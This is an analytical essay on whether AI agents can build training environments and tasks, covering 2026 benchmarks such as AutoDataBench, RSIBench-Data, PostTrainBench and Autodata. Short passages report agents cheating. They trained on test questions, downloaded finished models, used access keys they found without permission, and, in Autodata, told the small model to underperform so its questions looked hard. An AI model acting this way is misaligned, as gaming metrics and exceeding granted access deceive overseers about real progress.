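Compared with no training, shallow training lowered the agent's score by five points on one site and did not help on the other. The harm is uncertain, because five points is only about two tasks out of a few dozen. The advantage of deep training on Hugging Face is more convincing, at about six of 37 tasks. The agent also ran out of steps on fewer tasks, nine rather than 15. Pandya and colleagues think shallow environments encourage bad habits, such as repeating an action that has no effect, because easy tasks never penalise them.

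They then compared two ways of scaling up. First, they kept the set of worlds fixed and increased the number of successful attempts for the model to imitate from 6,400 to 20,000. Scores in the simulated applications kept rising, but results on two tests that use real websites did not improve much. The WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding more worlds continued to improve results in the simulations and on WebVoyager, where the model scored highest with the full set.

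Twelve worlds are too few to show how long this would continue, but Agent World Model's results show the same trend up to 526 environments. Together, the results suggest that an AI company can't make up for a lack of new environments by using more computing time in old ones. Automated researchers would have to keep producing environments that are both deep and different from earlier ones. Agent World Model shows that varied environments are easy to produce, and Echoverse shows that deep ones are possible, but neither has yet combined hundreds of environments with Echoverse's level of checking.

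The simulated worlds that helped also resembled the sites in the tests. For example, adding the code-hosting application to an earlier, smaller set raised the score on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of software to copy.

### What people still supplied

All of these systems started from existing material, but they differ in how many of the decisions people made. The table classifies them by the three degrees of automation introduced at the beginning: AI helping human builders, AI building from human seeds, and AI deciding what to build and judging the result.

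| System | What people supplied | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names, a list of industries to cover, and rules about which applications are suitable | Close to full: AI chose the individual applications and wrote the tasks and graders, but people chose the general kind of work |
| ASTRA | Tool documentation and collections of text from which to draw questions | Building from human seeds, with automatic checks |
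| AutoEnv | Review and revision of 25 of the 100 themes, and a final selection of 36 environments | Close to full for the other 75 themes, up to the final selection |
| Echoverse | Hand-written seeds, public datasets, the choice of applications, supervision and quality checks | Building from human seeds, with people supervising |
| DreamGym | An existing environment to imitate | Building from human seeds, if the original is human-made |

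AutoEnv provides a rough measure of how much human review helps. Of the themes that people reviewed before any agent wrote code, 80% led to an environment that passed all the checks, compared with 60% of those that a language model wrote alone. The reviewed environments also cost slightly less, at $3.48 instead of $4.33. With only 25 reviewed themes, the difference could partly be chance, but review plausibly helped by making the themes clearer. The unreviewed themes were more often vague or repetitive, which led to inconsistent rules.

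In Echoverse, people were less reliable at finding faults in the finished software. The broken guest control could pass an ordinary human check and became obvious only when agents tried to use it. This suggests that automated builders could take over much of the testing sooner than the choice of what to build. Echoverse has worlds for dates and search filters because evaluations had shown that agents were bad at both, and its seeds draw partly on such weaknesses. An automated researcher could probably learn to choose what to build from these weaknesses, but Echoverse did not test this. In Agent World Model, the generation process is fixed, so the trained agent's behavior does not affect which environments come next.

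The models used to build environments or teach were also generally much stronger than those being trained. GPT-5 wrote and graded environments for models with at most 14 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 demonstrated the tasks for Echoverse's nine-billion-parameter model. Such training can transfer much of a strong model's knowledge to a weaker one. In an intelligence explosion, however, the best available models would have to build environments that train their successors to surpass them. These experiments provide little evidence about whether they could, apart from the narrow lead of Echoverse's small model over GPT-5.4 in a few applications.

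## How well AI agents do the task-writer's job

People designed the pipelines behind EvoEnv, Agent World Model and Echoverse, and language models filled in the content. An automated AI researcher would have to do the whole job: find a model's weakness, think of a task that exercises it, build the task, measure its difficulty and revise it. During 2026, several research groups gave all or part of this job to general-purpose agents of the kind programmers use.

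Some groups inspected each task the agent delivered, as a buyer of training data would. Others trained a model on the agent's material and measured whether it improved.

### Writing one usable task

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test modelled on how data companies work. An agent receives an existing task and the full records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model the agent is supposed to help. The agent then has 45 minutes to write one new task with an instruction, a working environment and a grader. It may search the web, run DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its drafts, and check that its own solution passes its grader. The 24 existing tasks cover command-line work, scientific computing and office jobs that involve several applications.

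One original task was to find a customer's urgent email and post an alert about it on Slack. The target model solved it in all six attempts, so the model had nothing left to learn from it. The agent Kimi K3 wrote a harder task with the same tools, in which an engineer starting a shift reads ten emails and lists the critical incidents that are still open. An incident counts as closed if a later email reports that it is over. The target model solved this task in two of six attempts.

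Luo and colleagues score each delivery as

score = gate × difficulty × quality

A new task's score is the product of a gate, a difficulty term and a quality term. The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight serious defects and 1 otherwise. The defects include a grader that checks only whether a file exists, an answer that the solver can find in the supplied files, and a copy of the original with new names and numbers. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the task between one and four times out of six. Otherwise it is 0, because the task would teach little. A task that the target model always solves therefore scores 0 overall, even if it is otherwise flawless. Quality depends on whether the new task requires the same kinds of decision as the original. Claude Opus 5 lists about five such decisions for each original, then looks for them in the records of the target model's attempts at the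 new task. A task that covers three out of five gets full marks for quality.

Five agents wrote two tasks for each original.

| Agent | Tasks of useful difficulty | Share of these without defects | Quality of usable tasks | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.967 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.833 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.952 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
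| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.700 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.931 | 0.097 | $4.81 |

No agent reached a score of 0.20 out of 1. Each agent produced between five and ten usable tasks in 48 attempts. The agents were good at aiming a task at the right weakness but bad at judging how hard it would be.

Luo and colleagues read the records of the agents' work to find out why. The agents spent most of their time studying the target model's earlier attempts and didn't measure difficulty until the last few minutes. Some ran the target model once, made a large change to the task and delivered it without testing it again. Others added a subtle condition that made the task hard, then spelled it out in the instruction to be fair to the solver, which made the task easy again. The agents also tended to make tasks harder by adding steps and tightening tolerances instead of requiring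 decisions that need judgement.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was writing tasks for itself, had the highest share of tasks at a useful difficulty but the lowest score. The easiest way to match an original task's difficulty is to stay close to it. Seven of the model's 12 suitably difficult tasks had disqualifying defects. No other case in the test resembles a model producing its own training data, but one model is too few to tell whether writing for itself caused the problem.

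The agents did much better with more time. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and about 60% of its tasks were usable. Luo and colleagues also set it to its highest reasoning effort, so they can't say how much of the gain came from time. But time is a plausible explanation, because an agent can't work out a pass rate by reasoning alone and has to run the target model, adjust the task and run the model again.

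The cost of a usable task hardly changed, at $12.62 compared with $11.88. A developer could therefore get more usable tasks by spending more, but each would cost about the same. Both figures are far below the $200 to $2,000 that human-made tasks usually cost, but they cover only the agent's own computing. They leave out the cost of the target model's attempts, which the agent uses to measure difficulty, and of the checks by Claude Opus 5.

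The agents also had an easier job than many human task-writers. Each started with a good example, a fixed format and a record of what the target model found hard, and did not have to choose a field or decide what makes a task good. The cost is therefore for a new variation on an existing task, and a task for a job that nobody has yet simulated would probably cost more.

The difficulty measurement is also rough. A task that the target model solves only 5% of the time would still fall in the useful range in about 26% of tests, because one success in six attempts is enough. The rankings are uncertain too, because each area had only eight originals. Qwen3.8-Max came first in command-line work but produced no task of useful difficulty for office workflows, and some of that difference could be chance. Luo and colleagues tested no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 series model as a task-writer, so the results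 may understate what the best agents can do.

### Training a model on the agent's data

Luo and colleagues did not train a model on any of these tasks, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether training on a task that exposes a weakness also fixes it. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, tested agents by training a model on the data they produced. The agents had up to 16 hours and $500 of training costs to improve a 35-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. In each round, the agent prepared training data, a fixed service trained the model to imitate it, and the agent received the new scores and records of the model's attempts. It could then revise the data or stop.

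Four agents worked on six benchmarks: Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The table shows the target model's scores before training and after training with the least and most successful agents.

| Benchmark | Before training | Least successful agent | Most successful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing bugs) | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
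| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairing bugs) | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |

The model improved in 20 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark and got worse in the other four. No agent was best on every benchmark. Even on the three bug-repair benchmarks, which involve similar work, a different agent did best each time.

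The agents had help achieving these gains. They started with suitable code repositories or example tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the worked solutions for all of them. The target model therefore partly copied a much stronger model, as Echoverse's small model did. Meng and colleagues also used the same benchmark tasks to give the agents feedback and to calculate the final scores, and ran each combination only once.

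In 14 of the 24 combinations (58.33%), a later attempt scored higher than the agent's first valid one. Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that agents can learn from feedback, but luck could explain it, because the agents made a median of 4.5 valid attempts. If four attempts had different scores and came in random order, the first would be the best in a quarter of runs and a later one would beat it in the other 75%, which is higher than the observed rate.

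The other main result is that the agents kept working after their best attempt in 23 combinations. The last attempt scored lower than the best in 18 of these (78.26%) and matched it in the other five. By definition, no later attempt could beat the best one, so these figures sound worse than they are. An agent could also submit its best version, so the later attempts wasted money, sometimes a lot, but didn't lower the final score. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Terra reached its highest score after spending about $90, then spent another $97 without improving on it.

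Together, the two figures suggest that the agents were searching, with little steady progress between attempts. Some runs did include a real discovery. On AIME, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%. A higher effort setting also seemed to help. With it, Sonnet 5 built a much larger dataset for SWE-bench Verified, and the target model's final score was 52% instead of 35%, though this was again a single run.

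Meng and colleagues also tried something closer to self-improvement, having Kimi K2.6 prepare data to improve its own performance on SWE-bench Pro. The model scored 33% before any training. The first trained version the agent tested scored 8%, and the agent found that its conversion program had deleted the results of the model's tool calls from the training examples. After it fixed this and changed the training settings, the score rose to 21%.

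The best version reached 22%, but the agent had trained it for only one step on one tiny example, to check whether the training process was doing harm. A nearly unchanged model should still score about 33%, so either the process did some damage or the test of 100 tasks was noisy. The agent spent 12 hours and about $739 without getting back to the starting score. The model it was trying to improve was already a capable agent, which is harder to improve than the raw model in the main experiment. An automated researcher working on the best available model would face the same difficulty.

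### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

A training run on a batch of tasks produces one score, which doesn't show how much each task contributed. Buyers of training data therefore inspect each task before training, as Luo and colleagues did. A batch can pass this inspection and still be nearly useless. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 sound tasks that the target model solves half the time, but they all test the same skill, comparing two dates. The model would learn little after the first few dozen. In Bailey and colleagues' work on formal proofs, problems of suitable difficulty likewise failed to help when the task-writer had no information about what the solver still had to learn.

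Training on flawed tasks can also improve a model, as it did with Agent World Model's environments, which were often buggy. A model may improve for reasons unrelated to the tasks, such as better training settings or good solutions from a stronger model. In *RSIBench-Data* the agents chose some of the settings themselves, so even its score doesn't measure task-writing alone.

The most informative test would combine the two approaches. Agents and human experts would write tasks for the same weakness in a model, inspectors would check each task, and developers would train identical copies of the model on the two sets. This would show how many of the agents' tasks are usable and whether training on the usable ones improves the model as much as training on the experts' tasks.

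### Choosing data instead of writing it

An agent can also improve a model without writing any tasks, because many training datasets are already on the internet. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours with one H100, a powerful AI chip, to improve a small raw model on a given benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the raw models have one to four billion parameters, and the agent decides what data to use and how to train. The score is an average over four raw models and seven benchmarks.

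The raw models score about 7.5%. The best agent in the original paper scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the same models that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Agents have since improved. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) list an official score of 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, and they measured 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a similar set-up. Developers spend far more than ten hours of one chip's time on a released model, so the remaining gap is not a fair comparison of agents with people.

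Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An agent that did this while preparing data for its successor could report progress that hadn't happened.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested only how well agents choose data. The agents searched Hugging Face, a large public library of models and datasets, for data to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding at the same time. They had five rounds, with scores after each. The final tests used questions the agents never saw, so overfitting is less of a worry than in *RSIBench-Data*.

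Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, raising scores by an average of 2.3 points, or 9.2% of their starting values, across three models of three to seven billion parameters. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model, lowered them by 0.3. Even the best agent raised scores in some subjects while lowering them in others. With Opus 5, one model gained 14.8 points in medicine but lost 4.3 in mathematics. Part of the gain in medicine may have come from better formatting, since that model had often failed to end its answers properly.

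In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the best round came before the last. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't keep improving the models reliably. Chance would again produce this pattern, because the best of five rounds in random order comes before the last one 80% of the time. As in *RSIBench-Data*, the later rounds seem to have been about as good as the earlier ones.

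### Teaching agents to do the job

Most of these agents had no special training for preparing data. Gao and colleagues tested whether practice would help, and used AI to build a set of practice environments called RSI-Dojo. In each environment, an agent has to train a small model to do better on some dataset. To build the environments, a program collected papers from seven research conferences over three years, along with tasks from an existing library of tests. Agents then checked whether each paper or task came with usable data, found the scoring method, and got the software to run.

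Of 547 candidates, 315 ran successfully, and 281 passed the filters. One filter required GPT-5-mini to beat a small raw model by at least ten points, which removed tests that don't distinguish good models from bad ones. Stronger models then attempted the environments, and Gao and colleagues kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked sensibly and the trained model improved.

Training a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate these sessions raised its score on PostTrainBench from 13.1% to 30.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% in the same set-up. Much of the improvement was in basic competence. Before this training, the model completed at least one training run in only 15 of 28 cases, and afterwards it did so in all 28.

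This is good evidence that AI can build environments for AI research, the narrowest claim in the dispute. But RSI-Dojo relied on people to write the papers, collect the data and decide what each test should measure. Its environments also reward raising a known score, which is the engineering side of research, and don't test the choice of what is worth studying. Gao and colleagues did not use the trained model to train its successor. The model's skills were also limited by those of its teachers, whose attempts at difficult mathematics rarely led to improvement. The filters therefore removed most of those examples, and the trained model remained weaker in that area.

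*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that produces questions from computer science papers. The agent asks a model for a question with a reference answer and a rubric. A small model with four billion parameters and a large one with 397 billion then answer the question three times each. The agent keeps the question only if the large model averages at least 65%, the small one averages below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise, it explains what went wrong and asks for a new question from a different angle.

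The agent needed an average of 6.59 rounds to produce an accepted question. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy for the small model, and in 13% even the large model couldn't answer it reliably. First drafts usually asked for a general summary of the paper, while later ones asked about particular steps in its method. The agent produced about 2,800 accepted questions from more than 10,000 papers, and 1,300 of those questions passed a final quality check.

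Kulikov and colleagues trained one copy of the small model on these questions and, for comparison, another on the same number of questions written without the repeated testing.

| Test questions | Before training | Trained on questions written in one go | Trained on the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in one go | 0.630 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Written by the agent | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.632 |

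Training on the agent's questions led to better results on both tests, including the one that should have favoured the other training set. But the test questions came from the same kinds of source as the training questions, and the same model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the questions and graded the answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to give answers that Kimi grades highly.

Legal questions, by contrast, started out too hard. The small model averaged only 0.159 on the first drafts, often scoring zero. The agent made the questions easier, and the average rose to 0.283 after about five rounds per question. An agent therefore can't correct its difficulty estimates with a general rule such as "make everything harder". In AutoDataBench, too, the successful tasks included both harder and easier versions of the originals.

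Meta's earlier post *Autodata* describes an attempt to improve the agent itself. A second AI system read the records of failed questions and rewrote the agent's instructions and code, keeping only the changes that helped. Over 233 attempted changes, the share of questions that separated the small model from the large one rose from 12.8% to 42.4%. So AI can improve its own task-writing method when it has a clear target to measure against, though the trial checked progress on only 25 papers.

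Giving the agent a clear target can also lead it to cheat. The agent sometimes instructed the small model to perform badly, which made the question look harder without changing it. Some questions also depended on particular experimental figures from the paper, so they were difficult but taught little general reasoning. Meta's researchers had to notice both problems themselves, because the measured gap between the two models could look ideal in either case.

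### What developers say about their own training

In an April post, Meta's researchers say that removing people completely is unlikely to be desirable in current training, because data strongly affects both a model's abilities and its safety. They prefer what they call co-improvement, in which people do research together with the agent. This is an aim, and they don't say how much of the data for Meta's released models comes from such agents.

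DeepSeek's account of the large automated pipelines that built environments for its September model is also self-reported, and it too leaves unclear how much people contributed. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI includes a shorter version of PostTrainBench in the documentation for GPT-5.6. This suggests that OpenAI is interested in whether its models can train other models, but the test doesn't measure whether they can build environments.

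Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a scale that makes such statements easier to compare, rating the automation of each research task from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. At any of these three levels, a developer could truthfully say that AI builds its environments. The research-led forecast eventually requires something close to level 5, because having people approve every environment would limit how quickly AI researchers could produce them.

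Autodata's question-writing is probably near level 4. The agent works alone on each paper, but people chose the field, supplied the papers and set the thresholds. Echoverse has human supervisors and is perhaps at level 3 or 4.

### Strong results when people supply the tasks

The best agents do much better at other parts of AI development. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on six jobs, including training a language model from scratch, writing the software that runs a large model for users, and managing a cluster of chips. Each agent had four to 12 hours on powerful hardware, with no internet access and only basic starting code. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, beat the human baseline on five jobs and matched it on the sixth. On average, its scores were 25% better than the baselines.

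On the reinforcement learning job, Opus 5.5 only matched the human-built system. It had to build a system that lets a model practise command-line tasks and learn from the results. The model trained by Opus 5.5's system solved 53.3% of the test tasks, compared with 53.9% for the human-built system, a difference too small to be meaningful. But Zhou and colleagues supplied the 655 practice tasks, with their environments and graders. Opus 5.5 showed that it could build the software for learning from tasks, but it didn't have to write any tasks itself.

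Another job did test judgement about data, since the agent had to choose from about 1.1 terabytes of existing text to prepare a small model for later reinforcement learning. Opus 5.5 chose almost entirely worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and its model averaged 31.9% on three tests, compared with 17.5% for a published human recipe. This is a much clearer success at choosing data than any in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, though the human baselines were existing recipes and software, not the work of a team given 12 hours for the same problem.

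AutoDataBench and Singularity-Bench tested different sets of models, so comparing their results doesn't establish that AI can already do most of AI development except write tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 took both tests, and they also fell well short of the human baselines on Singularity-Bench, averaging between 37% and 66% of those baselines depending on the software they ran in. Their low task-writing scores may therefore reflect weaker models as much as a harder job. Running AutoDataBench with Opus 5.5 as the task-writer would help distinguish these explanations.

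## What it means for a task to be economically grounded

The tests of task-writing agents measured whether a task was sound, suitably hard and useful for raising a benchmark score. None measured whether anyone would pay for the work that the task imitates, and sceptics of self-made training data focus on this gap. Suppose automated researchers write a million tasks for office jobs, all of them solvable, varied and carefully graded, and a model masters every one. Sceptics argue that the model may still be barely better at a real office job, because the tasks, the simulated offices and the graders all came from an AI system's idea of office work. Where that idea is wrong, the model learns the mistake, and its test scores rise anyway because the tests come from the same source.

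What such tasks may lack is economic grounding, a tie between a training task and work that someone values. The tie has three parts:

- The task resembles work that someone would pay for.
- The simulated world responds as customers, colleagues and computer systems would.
- The grader rewards what the buyer of the work values.

A task can have some of these without the others. Coding tasks that developers mine from public software projects have the first two, since a programmer once wanted the bug fixed and real code responds to every edit. They are weaker on the third. A researcher at a newer AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but only some make good engineering trade-offs.

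### Settling a disputed insurance claim

An invented example shows how far an automated researcher could get without access to the business it simulates. A pipe leaks in a homeowner's kitchen, and she claims $40,000 for the damage. Her policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones, and the insurer's inspector thinks the pipe had been dripping for months. A claims handler has to read the file, decide what the policy covers, ask for missing evidence and make an offer that settles the dispute on acceptable terms. The table shows where the researcher could find material for a training task based on this job.

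| Part of the task | In public documents | Open to inference | Known only from later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the handler has to do | Policy wordings, insurance law, published rulings | What a claim file contains, and how often its documents conflict | Which kinds of dispute cost the insurer most |
| How the world responds | Deadlines, court procedure, building prices | How an angry claimant writes, what a plumber's report looks like | Whether the claimant accepts, complains or sues, and what the repair finally costs |
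| What the grader rewards | Legal duties towards customers | A sensible balance of speed, cost and courtesy | Whether the settlement held and the customer stayed |

The public documents cover a lot of the job, but they could mislead the researcher about what is typical. Published rulings come from disputes that the parties failed to settle, and claims with obvious answers rarely get that far. If the researcher copied the mix of cases in the rulings, the model would practise on close legal questions, while the insurer's everyday disputes might be about a missing receipt.

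Mistakes about how claimants respond can be expensive. Suppose a language model plays the homeowner and accepts any offer of $20,000 or more. A model trained against it will learn to offer exactly $20,000. Now suppose that only 40% of real claimants would accept this, and that the other 60% would take the dispute further, at an average total cost to the insurer of $45,000. The average cost of offering $20,000 is then

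0.4 × $20,000 + 0.6 × $45,000 = $35,000

If 90% of real claimants would accept $30,000, the higher offer works out cheaper:

0.9 × $30,000 + 0.1 × $45,000 = $31,500

The model has learned a habit that costs the insurer an extra $3,500 per claim, yet it scores perfectly in the simulation. Using a more intelligent language model to play the homeowner wouldn't necessarily help, because acceptance rates are facts about people that someone must first observe.

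The grader has a similar gap. An expert could write a rubric that rewards citing the right clause, adding up the damage correctly and explaining the decision politely. All of this is worth rewarding, but the insurer also wants the dispute to be over, and it learns only months later whether it is. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) similarly argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that a simple scoring script can't establish whether an AI would be an effective lawyer, because that includes winning in court. Until AI can learn by trial and error in the real world, they want specialists to build environments that simulate it faithfully. Specialists can fill part of the gap because they remember outcomes. A claims handler with 20 years' experience has seen how thousands of offers turned out, even if she has never written any of it down.

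### Goodhart's law and judging success

Goodhart's law, which gave Reed's essay its title, explains why an imperfect grader does more harm in training than in ordinary use. A measure may track quality well until it becomes a target, but then people or algorithms find ways to raise it that are unrelated to quality.

Among human claims handlers, for instance, those who attract the fewest complaints may be the best, because they read files carefully and explain their decisions. Suppose a researcher therefore rewards a model for settling claims without complaints, and the model learns to pay every claimant in full. The researcher then subtracts the payment from the reward, and the model starts making low offers to people who write hesitantly, because they seldom complain. An insurer would find the first problem in its accounts and perhaps learn of the second from its regulator, but a researcher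 who had only simulated claimants would see only a rising score.

Reed applies this to the automated researchers' own work. Suppose an AI system invents a new learning algorithm and can check whether it made the next model better at some job only by using a test the system wrote itself. The system will keep the algorithms that raise the score, so the test becomes a target for the research as well as for the training. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders had accepted on SWE-bench, the bug-repair benchmark. He also mentions that Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but plays it rather badly, since good advice is easier to imitate than a winning strategy.

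Experience at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, supports Reed even in coding, where automatic checks work best. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes scores on public benchmarks as only loosely related to how useful a model is in practice. Cursor compared two public bug-repair benchmarks with tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The public tasks typically required changes to seven to ten lines of code, compared with 181 for the engineers' tasks. The engineers' requests were also shorter, at 390 characters compared with 1,185 or more, so the model had to work out what they wanted. In one request, an engineer complained that a program reported failure although its second and third attempts had succeeded, and pointed to the logs. The cause was a fault in a different tool. Cursor has an interest in promoting a benchmark on which its own model does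 well, but that interest does not easily explain the differences in length, which are easy to measure.

Reed's conclusion that automated researchers couldn't judge success in most fields goes further than this evidence supports. An automated researcher could check the answers in much of a claims handler's job. For example, it could hide the result of a published ruling and ask a model to predict it, or add an exclusion to a policy and see whether the model notices. Choosing between two learning algorithms is also easier than measuring how good either is at a job, because the test only has to rank them correctly, which it can do even if it overstates every model's ability by half. The test fails if one algorithm is better at exploiting it, and this becomes more likely the longer the researcher optimises against it.

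### Better data than any person could supply

Forethought distinguishes three ways training data can fall short. There may be too little of it, it may show a skill at too low a standard, or it may not cover the skill at all. For the second problem, it argues that AI can produce better examples than any human expert by spending longer on them.

Suppose a model interprets an insurance policy correctly 70% of the time when it has a minute to read it, and 90% of the time when it has a day to search for precedents and check its reasoning. The researcher trains a second model on the day-long analyses, and that model can do much of the same work in a minute. Given a day, the second model produces even better examples for training the next model. This process, called iterated distillation and amplification, uses a lot of computing but doesn't need an expert who is better than the model.

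For the insurance job, the method should work well on questions that careful reading can settle, such as whether the policy covers the leak and which evidence is missing. It wouldn't help much with the offer, because a model that has never seen how claimants respond can only guess whether this one would accept $20,000. A day's thought would make the guess more elaborate, and a successor trained on it would learn the same guess.

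Forethought would probably agree, since it treats this as a gap in coverage. It accepts that AI companies will lack data on most jobs even after an intelligence explosion. It is confident about standards mainly for AI research, which a company can study as closely as it likes because the work happens on its own computers. For other jobs, it relies on recordings of people at work and, where a role is unusual, on AI systems that follow individual employees as apprentices do.

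The four months of recordings that Forethought suggests would show how claims handlers make offers, but many disputed claims would still be open when the recordings ended. An insurer's closed files could supply the missing outcomes, since they contain both the offers and what happened afterwards. But they would provide little evidence about offers that no handler had made. They are also confidential, and Forethought notes that AI vendors currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

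Reed and Forethought therefore hold similar views on what it takes to learn this job. Even during the explosion, Forethought wants AI companies to test new learning methods on a few real tasks. The two still disagree about how many real tasks an automated researcher needs and how early it needs them.

### Whether cheap tasks waste computing

If real records are hard to get, a developer can pay experts to put what they know into tasks. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that cheaper tasks cost more in the end. The three founded Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have a commercial interest in this claim.

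Their estimate of $2,400 in computing per task starts from the price of using Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was $15 per million tokens. They expected an attempt at a task to take 500,000 tokens within a year, with 64 attempts per task in each training run. That makes

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

per run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. At the 100,000 tokens that were typical when they wrote, the total for five runs comes to $480, close to the $500 that they considered the least a developer should then spend on a task. Since a model needs both computing and good tasks, they argue, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on a task and then spend $2,400 training on it.

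The $2,400 figure is probably too high, because the price of a model includes the seller's profit. If the computing costs a third of the price, the total is $800. The argument for good tasks still holds at that level, but it favours human-made ones only if AI can't make good ones. An automated researcher with $800 of computing at stake could sensibly spend $100 or more testing and revising each task before training on it. The agents in AutoDataBench produced usable tasks for about $12, though nobody checked whether those tasks were as good as an expert's.

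Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, a period that has now ended, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and increasingly abandon automatically generated ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported prices of $200 to $2,000 early in 2026, so developers do pay for quality, if somewhat less than predicted. But they have not abandoned automation. DeepSeek has built large automated pipelines, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version.

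Mechanize's founders disagree with Reed. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, they believe simulated workplaces will eventually be enough to train AI for any computer job. They think current environments fall short because they lack things like internet access, realistic software and other agents to work with, all of which a developer could add without deploying the model.

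### Training in one detailed company

Surge AI, which also sells environments, tested what a model can learn from a single detailed workplace. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the customer support desk of a fictional online shop for computer parts. Its records cover more than 2,500 customers, orders, products, warranties and other items, and the model works with them through 23 tools. One task is to check whether the parts in an order fit together, recommend a replacement for any that don't and work out the new price. Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each.

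The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 of these tasks in a single pass, with 16 attempts at each. A language model judged the final answers, and the reward was the share of rubric criteria the answer met. In the CoreCraft test, an answer had to meet every criterion to pass.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, 150 unseen tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
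| τ²-bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Tool Decathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (several function calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple (single function calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The model improved on every test, including Tool Decathlon, whose tasks range from grading coursework to managing servers. It also became more reliable there, solving 17.6% of the tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%.

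Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment, but they didn't test this. They trained one model in one environment and left the comparison with simpler or synthetic versions to future work. Agent World Model's environments, which GPT-5 wrote for very little money, also raised scores on τ²-bench and a version of BFCL. The models and test versions differ too much to compare the size of the gains, but models can clearly improve on this kind of test without environments that experts built to be realistic.

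One detail of CoreCraft does show what realism can add. Its search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. Asked for all the November orders of a product, GPT-5.2 got exactly ten, the earliest from 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A model could hardly learn to avoid this mistake in Agent World Model, where an average database table has about seven records. Echoverse also suggests that realism helps, since its shallow worlds gave no benefit on real websites.

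By the three-part standard, CoreCraft's tasks closely resemble paid work, and its databases are realistically messy. Its grader is weaker because it rewards what experts expect a good answer to contain. For example, a rubric can require an email about a late parcel to name the carrier and the next steps. The customers are simulated, so the score doesn't depend on whether a real customer would be satisfied and order again.

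### Learning from real users

Cursor has gone further by training on how its users react. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company deploys a version of its agent, Composer, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor chose this method because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

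In a trial with users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, although Composer had already gone through extensive simulated training. The result is only partly relevant to the dispute because Cursor didn't compare this model with one given the same amount of extra training on synthetic tasks.

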